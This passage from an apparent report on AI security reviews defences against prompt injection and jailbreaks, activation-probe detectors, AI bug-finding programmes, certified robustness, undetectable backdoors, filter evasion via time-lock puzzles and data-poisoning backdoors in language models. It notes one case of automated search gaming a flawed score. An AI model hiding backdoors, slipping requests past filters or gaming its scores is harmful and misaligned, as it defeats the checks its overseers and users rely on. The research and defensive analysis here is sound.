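| Llama 8B | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
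| Llama 8B | Hijacked after imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons with RL-Hammer. The largest difference was for Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning, where attackers hijacked 19 of the 40 tasks against the PISmith defence and 11 against the RL-Hammer defence. The other differences were one or two tasks, and even a difference of eight could be due to chance. The results therefore don't establish that extra attacks make a defence worse, but PISmith's collection brought no clear benefit for Qwen3-4B despite containing two-thirds more attacks against that model.

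How the model learned from the attacks mattered at least as much as which collection it learned from. After training on the same 7,132 attacks, Qwen3-4B could be hijacked on 12.5 per cent of the tasks if it learned by imitation and 47.5 per cent if it learned by reinforcement learning. But imitation also made the agents less useful, which may partly explain why they were harder to hijack. Llama completed 40.2 per cent of ordinary tasks before training and 16.5 per cent after imitation on PISmith's attacks.

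The rates in the table are not estimates for ordinary use, because He and colleagues chose 40 tasks on which fixed attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B. On the other hand, the adaptive attacks relied on a small 4-billion-parameter model, so a stronger attacker might have succeeded more often.

### Why variety may matter more than number

A large collection of attacks can teach a model little if the attacks are too similar. Suppose ten tricks can hijack an agent, and a hundred examples of a trick are enough to teach the agent to resist it. Training on 1,000 attacks spread evenly over the ten tricks would teach the agent to resist them all, while training on 7,000 attacks that use the same two tricks would leave it vulnerable to the other eight.

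RL-Hammer and PISmith both try to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer reports that its attacking model satisfied this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith rewards less predictable wording but reduces that reward once attacks succeed often enough.

To identify the strategies behind the attacks' wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They then reduced thousands of descriptions to a short list of recurring tricks, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished or disguising the attacker's request as an item on a to-do list.

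Another language model rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each tool's list of tricks explained a set of attacks that the tool had not produced. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama. PISmith's score stopped improving after the second of nine rounds. Both tools kept collecting attacks, but by this measure they were hardly finding new tricks.

PIPETTE gives the attacking model a bonus for novelty:

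bonus = success × (1 − E)

Here success is 1 or 0, and E is the rating of how well the known tricks explain the new attack. A working attack earns a bonus of 0.1 if E is 0.9, and 0.8 if E is 0.2. A failed attack earns nothing, so the model can't get the bonus by writing nonsense. The system updates its list of tricks every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the model can't earn the bonus again by returning to them. With this change, the ratings rose to about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama.

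PIPETTE also changes the retraining. Like RETA, it has the agent check each action against the user's request, after first looking for attempts to redirect it in the latest material. The training also scores the agent's output word by word:

score = log [ P(word | told to ignore the attack) / P(word | told to obey it) ]

If a word has a probability of 0.60 when the agent is told to ignore the planted text and 0.15 when it is told to obey it, the score is log 4, or about 1.4, and the training makes the word more likely. A single reward for the whole task can't guide the training as precisely, because an agent that obeys the attacker and one that gives up halfway both receive zero. Qwen3-4B completed 65.0 per cent of ordinary tasks after PIPETTE's training, up slightly from 61.9 per cent before it.

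The complete system cut the success rate of the stronger of the two adaptive attacks from 92.5 to 10 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, from 70 to 5 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B and from 17.5 to 2.5 per cent for Llama. The 10 per cent figure comes from four tasks out of 40, so the true rate for GPT-OSS-20B on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 per cent.

These results don't prove that variety made the difference, because PIPETTE's collection was the largest as well as the most varied, and the researchers did not compare collections of equal size. Nobody checked the language model's ratings against human judgement, and He and colleagues tested their own defence. The attack was also fairly weak. It hijacked the undefended Llama model on only 17.5 per cent of tasks, whereas the search program in *The Attacker Moves Second* beat an undefended Gemini model every time.

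The researchers also attacked and retrained each model only once, so the experiment left out the last step of the loop. They point out that retraining can create new weaknesses, which only another round would reveal. But a hardened target may give the attacking model too few successes to learn from, and a defence that keeps retraining on outside material is open to poisoning.

*AutoPI* (2026) also describes an attack tool designed to find substantially different injections instead of copies of one that works. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, concludes that when a seller says it has tested an AI agent against thousands of successful attacks, the buyer should ask how many were really the same attack.

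### Google's automated search for better detectors

Automated research can also look for new designs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used it to look for new ways to detect users who ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Their detectors, called activation probes, are small models that take as input the numbers Gemini computes internally while it processes a request. Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model read the same request.

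The researchers gave a simple probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and the best one closed about half the gap between the original probe's error and the lowest error the researchers thought possible.

The table compares that design with the original, with one the researchers developed themselves, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a detector. The overall error is a weighted average of missed attacks and false alarms, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most.

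| Detector | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed attacks disguised as stories | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 4.8% | 11.3% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Researchers' probe | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

AlphaEvolve's probe did about as well as the researchers' new probe, since the difference in overall error could easily be due to chance. AlphaEvolve's probe was much better than the original on very long prompts but missed more known jailbreaks. It also raised fewer false alarms on short requests, which may account for some of the extra misses. The score AlphaEvolve optimised did not include jailbreaks, so the search did not penalise probes for missing them.

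The choice of score caused other problems. When the team used AlphaEvolve to improve the jailbreaks in its tests, some early versions made the text so long that it crashed the servers. Until the team corrected the rule, the scoring program counted a missing answer as a successful attack, so these versions scored well without being better jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues recommend automated search for problems that researchers can reduce to one or a few numbers, but warn that building a reliable test takes a lot of work.

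Their findings helped Google deploy such probes, but they write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". This suggests a disadvantage for defenders. An attacker's program can often check immediately whether an attack worked, but a defender wants to know whether a system will resist attacks that nobody has tried yet, which a program can measure only indirectly, using the attacks it has. *Claudini* reports that AI agents have already produced stronger attack methods than people had.

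### Bugs that stay fixed and weaknesses that don't

The balance between attackers and defenders is different for ordinary software bugs. In 2026, an Anthropic model found a bug in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificate that identifies a website and run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The bug was in particular lines of code, which a patch corrected. Installing the patch removes the bug from a device, and a programmer can test that the forged certificate no longer works.

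As participants in CSET's workshop pointed out, there may be no faulty line of code to correct when a trained model has a flaw. Developers can retrain the model, as PIPETTE does, but they can only estimate how often attacks still succeed and can't list all the ones that would. A discovery about one model may help with others, but the repair doesn't transfer to them as a software patch does.

Automated research on ordinary bugs has produced some of the best results for defenders. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition to build systems that find and repair bugs without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. Together they found 54 of the vulnerabilities (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68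 per cent). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 per cent and 25 per cent.

The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied patches for 11. On average, a patch took 45 minutes and each task cost about $152. DARPA compares this with the rewards that companies pay people who report bugs, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison makes the systems look somewhat cheaper than they are, because the $152 evidently doesn't include two years of development.

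DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source, so attackers can use them too. An attacker needs only the part that finds bugs, while a defender also has to write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything and persuade users to install it.

### Early access and the shortage of repairs

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not yet willing to release publicly. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair important software before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join. The company hoped to "enable a permanent advantage for defenders".

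LRQA's *UK Cyber FY26 The Defenders Window Threat Intelligence Report* describes another early-access programme, called TAC, which is open to thousands of verified defenders. It adds that with the right expertise, public models may come much closer to the restricted ones than the publicity suggests. If so, early access gives defenders less of a lead.

The model found bugs faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May, partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the vulnerabilities the model had rated high or critical in these projects. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

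Anthropic had by then reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. They were already dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports, and a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic also pointed out that the programme was still young. By convention, developers have 90 days to fix a bug before its finder publishes it.

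The backlog has since grown. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (9 November 2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic. Only 7,349 were public, and Anthropic's records marked 217 as fixed. Since September there had been nearly 12,000 new findings and 15 more fixes.

The figure of 217 is too low for the whole programme. Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says that maintainers sometimes patch a bug without announcing it. Counts of the bugs themselves also differ. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported in October that the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws, more than three times VulnCheck's total. VulnCheck's total may leave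 out flaws that partners found in their own software.

Withholding the details of unfixed bugs, as Anthropic does, protects users but makes the programme hard for outsiders to assess. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the lack of detail a big problem and disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The totals also overstate the value of the findings. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

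Repairs come much faster when a company is responsible for its own code. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They could change the code themselves, without waiting for a volunteer to review a report. Repairs are therefore limited more by a shortage of people with the time and authority to accept patches than by a shortage of AI that can write them.

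A bug remains dangerous until it is patched, even if defenders know about it. Attackers with a comparable model may find it too, and a published patch shows them where to look on machines that haven't installed it. So far there is little sign that attackers are exploiting the bugs linked to Anthropic. VulnCheck identified 442 such entries in the CVE list and knew of attacks using only two of them.

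Both the AI Cyber Challenge and Project Glasswing look mainly for bugs in ordinary software. They can make an AI system safer by repairing the programs around its model, such as the code that limits which files an agent may open. They don't stop the model from treating a false log entry as true or following an instruction hidden in a web page.

### Why attackers may gain first

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert assessment published in June, predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term and may favour defenders later. AI can shorten much of an attacker's work, including gathering information about a target, finding a vulnerability, writing code to exploit it and deceiving employees. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without interrupting the organisation's work. AI can speed up parts of this,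 but a hospital, for example, still has to decide when it can restart a server. The slow repairs under Project Glasswing fit this account.

The assessment also relies on the argument that a defender has to protect everything, whereas an attacker needs to succeed only once. This is true of getting in, but most serious intrusions take several steps. If an intruder has to take five steps and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). AI could raise that chance by monitoring more of the steps, provided that staff can deal with the extra alarms.

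The longer-term hope is that AI will let defenders work continuously. Today an organisation may test its network once a year and install patches once a month. AI systems could look for vulnerabilities, write patches, watch for intruders and respond to them all the time, using a shared, up-to-date picture of the network. The National Academies expect this advantage to be hard for attackers to copy, because attackers usually can't see inside a defender's systems as the defender can.

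How long attackers keep the advantage depends partly on policy. The assessment predicts that limits on access to the strongest models will buy some time, but will not last as similar models spread around the world. In ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem* (2026), Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University, one of the assessment's authors, said it is "not sufficient to just limit the release of technology" and that the length of the dangerous period will depend on coordination, investment and incentives. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports that another author, the consultant Paul England, described the central task as shortening that period.

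This optimism applies more to ordinary software than to AI models. Continuous patching helps because a repaired bug stays repaired, although new code brings new bugs. According to the assessment, defenders will also have to secure AI systems themselves, and generative AI offers no clear guarantees about how it will behave. Organisations that build their continuous defence from such systems give attackers new systems to fool. An attacker who can automate thousands of attempts, as DARPA's AI Forge programme expects, would be well placed to look for weaknesses.

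Nobody has a good way to measure which side is ahead. The National Academies found no widely accepted method of evaluating how well AI systems perform attack or defence tasks, so their forecast rests on expert judgement. *Frontier AI’s Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) addresses the same question with broader evidence from benchmark results, a literature review and a survey of experts. Benchmarks can show which tasks models perform well, but not how quickly a hospital will install a patch. Experts who know how organisations work can help fill that gap, though a survey only records what they expect. Those expectations can date quickly, and the paper first appeared in April 2025, a year before Project Glasswing began.

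For ordinary bugs, a more direct measure would compare the time from a bug's discovery to its repair on most affected machines with the time an attacker needs to exploit it. Defenders gain only if the repair time shrinks faster than the exploit time. For learned weaknesses, a comparable measure would be how much an attacker has to spend to hijack each new model with the best attack available at the time.

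## Whether any amount of research could remove these weaknesses

A later attack can't overturn a proof whose assumptions hold. Researchers have proved that certain attacks on a model can't work, and that certain defences can't work either. Both kinds of proof depend on assumptions that may not hold for a real attacker or defender.

### What a certificate guarantees

*Certified robustness* is a mathematical guarantee that no change smaller than a stated size to a model's input will alter its output. The guarantee includes changes nobody has thought of, whereas adversarial training prepares a model for attacks like those its developers tried.

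A widely applicable way to get such a guarantee is *randomised smoothing*. To classify an image, a program makes many copies, adds random noise to each and has the model classify them all. The most common answer becomes the final one. Slightly changing the original image hardly changes the collection of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much either. The winning answer stays the same for any change smaller than

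R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here R is the certified radius, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A is the probability that the model gives the winning answer for a noisy copy. The runner-up's probability is p_B. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image.

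If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. At that distance, the most damaging change could bring both p_A and p_B to 0.5, which is a tie.

The program can only estimate these probabilities from a sample, so it uses a cautious lower limit for p_A and an upper limit for p_B. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the sample shows with 99.9 per cent confidence only that p_A is above about 0.993. With σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agreed, the radius would be 1.91, so a hundred times as much computing extends the guarantee by about 55 per cent. Adding more noise doesn't always increase the radius, because it also makes the image harder to recognise. If doubling σ to 1 reduced p_A to 0.7 and raised p_B to 0.3, the radius would fall from 0.64 to 0.52.

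A radius of 0.64 is small for an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which programs usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. An attacker who changed all of them equally could change each by only 0.0017, less than half a step on the usual 255-step scale, before leaving the certified region. In the "toy" problem that Rando and colleagues consider largely unsolved, the attacker can change each number by up to 8 steps, for a total distance of up to about 12, or 19 times the radius.

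### Why a certified model can still be insecure

In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that people misunderstand what a certificate measures. A certificate shows that small changes to the input won't change the model's answer, but not that the answer is right. If an attacker alters a hostile input enough that the model confidently calls it harmless, the program will certify the wrong answer. In their extreme example, a classifier that gives every input the same answer with a score of 0.75 can certify all its answers, however many are wrong. An intrusion detector that always answered "harmless" in this way would certify that answer for every attack.

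A certificate can also help an attacker who sees it. It shows that no change within a certain region around the input will succeed, so the attacker can search outside that region. Cullen and colleagues therefore want companies to show certificates only to people they trust.

Attackers may also make changes that the certificate doesn't cover. Rotating an image slightly can change thousands of pixels by large amounts, although a person sees the same object. The invented two-feature intrusion detector described earlier has the same problem. The smallest change that evaded it was 1.34 long, so a certificate with a radius of 1.3 would have been correct. An attacker could still have evaded the detector by halving the speed of the search, which moved the flow by 1.5, outside the certificate's radius.

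Cullen and colleagues accept that a limited guarantee is better than none, but they expect companies that read the word "guaranteed" to neglect other protections. They offer no evidence that companies have done so, and clearer wording could remove much of the danger. The guarantee's small radius and its mismatch with real attacks are harder to fix, especially for language models, where no simple measure of distance between inputs applies.

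### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A company that pays someone else to train a model may want to check it for backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases no efficient test can find one. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

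In their example, a bank commissions a model to decide on loans. A dishonest provider delivers one that works well but approves any application containing a secret pattern, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. The provider can then sell the pattern to applicants.

One version works with any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The provider adds a hidden check to the model. If a few details of an application form a valid signature for the rest, the model gives whatever answer the provider wants. Without the key, a bank that can only send queries can't find any input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who looks inside the model might still notice the check.

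The other version withstands even that examination, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model: neural networks with a single hidden layer and models that use random Fourier features. Training for both begins with random numbers. The provider replaces these with numbers that look random but conceal a key, then follows the agreed training procedure. No efficient program can distinguish the result from a clean model, even if it has the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

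The proof also limits what anyone can certify. A provider could deliver a classifier that a small change to any input can fool, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a perfectly robust one. Randomised smoothing is consistent with this result because it certifies a new classifier, which takes a vote of the delivered classifier's outputs on noisy copies of the input.

The bank still has several options, because it can disable a backdoor without finding it:

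- *Adding noise.* Random noise can destroy the secret pattern if it is larger than the changes the backdoor relies on. A provider who knows how much noise the bank will add can design a backdoor that survives it.
- *Controlling the training.* The bank can supply the random numbers itself and require a proof that the provider followed the agreed procedure. This makes training more expensive. It also helps less if the bank is paying for the provider's expertise, because the bank may then be unable to specify the procedure.
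- *Training the model further.* This may disrupt some backdoors, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature version can survive it.

An attacker who can only poison the training data has much less power than a dishonest provider. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only by marking some training examples as triggers and others as ordinary. If training can teach the model the rule that separates them, a defender with the same number of marked examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model can't learn it and the backdoor never works.

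Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rule improved together. When it depended on a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, neither rose above chance. But a defender may have no examples of the trigger to learn from, and Kaneko's proof covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a model has one.

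### What a prompt filter cannot see

Many companies filter users' prompts before passing them to a language model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that run much faster than the model and can't look inside it. The paper proves that for some models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones.

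The proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The classic puzzle starts with a number a and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N:

s = a^(2^t) mod N

The maker chooses N as the product of two secret primes, p and q. Knowing them lets the maker replace 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). Suppose N = 7 × 11 = 77, a = 2 and t = 10. A solver has to square ten times, but the maker calculates that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6 × 10 = 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With a large N and a billion squarings, the maker still finishes almost at once. The solver can't go faster by using more computers, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

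In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the wording of an ordinary-looking text. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it and carries out the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't detect the request.

Ball and colleagues designed the model in their proof to behave this way. They showed that such models can exist, but not that today's chatbots decode hidden puzzles. A filter could still catch ordinary attacks. The proof also doesn't rule out an effective filter that has as much computing power as the model, or one that uses the model's internal calculations, as Google's activation probes for Gemini do. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the same problem of trust. But a company could train the filter for a much narrower task, and doubling the computation may be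 worthwhile before an agent makes a payment.

They also proved stronger results for a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, no efficient filter can recognise the harmful prompts, even if it has more time than the model. This is more relevant to a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust than to one that trained its own.

Filtering the model's answers has limits too. Ball and colleagues showed that even a filter more powerful than the model can be unable to tell harmful answers from safe ones. Their proof uses a definition of harm that no efficient program can check. That definition may fit a business plan whose bad effects appear years later, but many harms an agent can do are easy to check. For example, a program can determine whether an email is going to a stranger without judging the text that led the agent to send it.

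One simple defence is to rewrite every prompt, which might destroy a hidden puzzle. The proof against this defence assumes that a watermark, a hidden pattern showing which model wrote a text, can survive the same rewriting. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet fully proved this for any watermark.

They conclude that external filters can't make a model safe, but their theorems support only the narrower claim that filters alone can't guarantee safety for every possible model. They defend studying contrived cases by pointing to a 2016 theft of more than 60 million dollars from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, which exploited a flaw that had once seemed artificial. The example is a fair warning, though flaws that never proved exploitable in practice attract less attention.

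### What the mathematics of 2026 changed

All these negative results assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. AI systems solved several famous problems in 2026 and found new attacks on some forms of cryptography, so an assumption that seemed safe in 2022 needs to be re-examined.

| Negative result | Assumption | Relevant public findings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor hidden from anyone limited to queries | Some digital signature scheme is secure | One scheme, HAWK, is significantly weaker |
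| Fully hidden backdoor, random Fourier features | Certain problems about general lattices are hard | New support for the assumption |
| Fully hidden backdoor, one-layer network | Finding a planted pattern in a random network is hard | None of the findings discussed here |
| Fast prompt filters fail | Time-lock puzzles exist | Larger numbers factored, but no shortcut for repeated squaring |
| All efficient prompt filters fail if the model shares a secret | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | No general method of reversing them |

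The most surprising result was the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, in which a program has to decide whether some set of yes-or-no values satisfies a long list of simple conditions. It held that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of values, n. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms take

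2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where O hides a constant factor. This grows more slowly than exponential time, but only slightly. Brunner and colleagues think an older and weaker hypothesis remains plausible, under which no algorithm can reduce the exponent to n^0.99, or to any other fixed power of n below 1. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that methods of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ values, a number with some 1,800 digits.

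The theorems about backdoors and filters rely on problems that no efficient algorithm can solve, not on the refuted hypothesis. An algorithm can be faster than exponential without being efficient in this sense. For example, mathematicians have had faster-than-exponential methods for factoring for decades, and users of RSA encryption, which relies on factoring being hard, have responded with longer keys.

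The lattice findings are more closely related to the assumptions behind the hidden backdoors. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and several new encryption standards depend on problems about lattices with extra algebraic structure. On 30 November Anthropic published a method for attacking some of these structured lattices with a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a body of expert cryptographers, assessed the findings the same day. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that against current standards the new attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. The attack doesn't apply to general, unstructured lattices, and other findings in the collection strengthen the case for their security. The hidden backdoor for random Fourier features relies on general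 lattices, so the assumption behind it is, if anything, better supported than before.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported the attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that no production system was using. The backdoor proof needs only one secure signature scheme, so the failure of a particular candidate doesn't undermine it.

Time-lock puzzles are more exposed, because anyone who factors N can use the maker's shortcut, but an attacker can make factoring harder by choosing a larger N. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts the cost of factoring a 260-digit RSA number in September at roughly 400,000 dollars. It estimates that a 1,024-bit number would cost 30 million dollars and that a 2,048-bit number is about a hundred billion times beyond the reach of ordinary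 computers.

A powerful quantum computer could factor even those numbers, but time-lock puzzles don't have to depend on factoring. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) describes a framework that needs no assumptions from number theory, and *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) discusses constructions that may resist quantum computers.

This assessment covers only what is public. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) reports that AI companies have also privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. US authorities judged there was no immediate and widespread threat. Goldwasser co-authored both sets of negative theorems and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She believes AI may help researchers find fundamental limits on what it takes to break a system.

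If future research overturned these assumptions, the proofs that certain defences are impossible would no longer hold. But this would be bad news for defenders, who rely on the same mathematics to protect passwords and payments. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that even a proof that P = NP (that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve) would matter in practice only if the solving method were efficient enough.

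### Whether larger models resist attack better

The theorems do not show whether ordinary progress in AI makes ordinary attacks less effective. In the developers' results described earlier, the more capable of two models was sometimes easier to attack.

Such comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability, because the models also differ in their security training. A better experiment would train models of several sizes in the same way and attack them all with equal effort.

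Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied data poisoning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones correspondingly more text. About 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor equally well in all the models, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean data. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data.

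Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed percentage matters more as training collections grow. Suppose 250 documents are enough to poison a collection of 10 million. If the attacker needed a fixed percentage, poisoning a collection of a billion would take 25,000. If the number is constant, it would still take 250, and a random check of one document in a thousand would have about a 78 per cent chance of missing them all.

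The result is evidence against the idea that size alone protects a model, but it has limits. In the main experiments, the trigger made the model produce gibberish, which is of little use to most attackers. A more useful backdoor might require more documents. The models were also small by current standards.

Adding clean data can even make poisoning more effective, as Clarke and colleagues found with small models in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026). In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on poisoned lists of numbers meant to make it answer in German when a trigger was present. Trained only on those lists, the model never answered in German. Mixing in clean lists of the same kind made the backdoor work. For a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest at an intermediate share of poisoned data and almost disappeared when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

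Clarke and colleagues suggest that contrast is the reason. If every example has both the trigger and the German influence, the model can associate German with the task in general rather than with the trigger. Clean examples of the same task have neither, so the trigger becomes the best explanation for the difference. Unrelated training data weakened the effect but did not remove it.

A company that tests a supplier's data by training a small model on that data alone could therefore miss the poison and activate it later by adding its own clean examples. To reduce this risk, the company would have to test the combined data it intends to use.

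Neither study measures how well a more capable model resists prompt injection or jailbreaks. Such a model could be better at recognising tricks, but it could also understand a disguised request that a simpler filter misses. Attackers have access to better models too, so a fair test would have to give the attacker a model of the same generation as the target.

### Security as a cost to the attacker

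In security, a defence succeeds if an attack costs more than it brings in, even if the attack is still possible. A burglar with enough time can open any safe, so a bank buys one that takes longer to open than the police take to arrive.

For an attacker who wants money, the calculation is:

profit = n × (p × g − c) − F

Here F is the cost of finding a working attack, n is the number of targets, and c is the cost of trying the attack on each target. The attack succeeds on a share p of the targets, and each success earns the attacker g. Suppose someone spends 50,000 dollars finding a prompt injection that earns 100 dollars each time it works. The table shows how many users the attack must reach for the attacker to break even.

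| Share of users on whom it works | Cost per user | Profit per user | Users needed to recover $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0.10 | $0.10 | 500,000 |
| 0.1% | $0.10 | None | Never profitable |
| 0.1% | $0.01 | $0.09 | About 556,000 |

Halving the success rate makes the attack unprofitable, but a tenfold fall in the cost per user makes it almost as profitable as before. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that AI is making sophisticated attacks cheaper, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A defender who measures only the success rate would miss this fall in cost.

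To show that an AI system meets the standard, its owner would need to know:

- *The cost of finding an attack.* Testers would have to adapt their attacks to the defence and record money, computing and working time.
- *How far one discovery spreads.* An attack that works on every customer of the same model is worth more than one that needs fresh work for each company.
- *The gain from a success.* This depends on what the model can do. An assistant that can pay up to 50 dollars without approval is a less attractive target than one that can empty an account.
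- *The risk of being caught.* Logging failed attempts can raise the attacker's expected costs even if the model is no harder to fool.
- *How quickly the costs change.* The owner would have to repeat the test whenever attackers gain access to a better model or a better method.

Certificates can't replace these measurements. Researchers have used the certified radius to indicate how much effort an attack takes, but Cullen and colleagues reject this because attackers can use the certificate to guide an attack. Changes that move an input far from the original, such as rotating an image, may also be easy to make.

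Researchers can estimate the cost of factoring well. The 260-digit number cost roughly 400,000 dollars to factor, and they can extrapolate to larger numbers because they understand how the best public method slows down as numbers grow. AI helped the team adapt and run the software, but the method was unchanged. Nobody has a comparable cost curve for language models. If testers spend 100,000 dollars without breaking a model, someone with a new idea may still break it the next day for 10 dollars. A measured cost is only an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack, and it becomes a more convincing estimate as more people try and fail to find a cheaper attack.

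Data poisoning makes this standard hard to meet. If an attacker needs the same number of documents whatever the model's size, larger models are hardly any more difficult to poison, while the possible gain rises with every company that uses the model. The model's owner can still make the attack harder by checking where training data comes from, or reduce the gain by limiting what the model may do.

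Some attackers don't want money. A government trying to disable a power grid may accept a large financial loss, so the useful comparison is between the cost of the attack and what the government can spend. A defence that protects an online shop may therefore not be enough for the grid, even if both use the same model.
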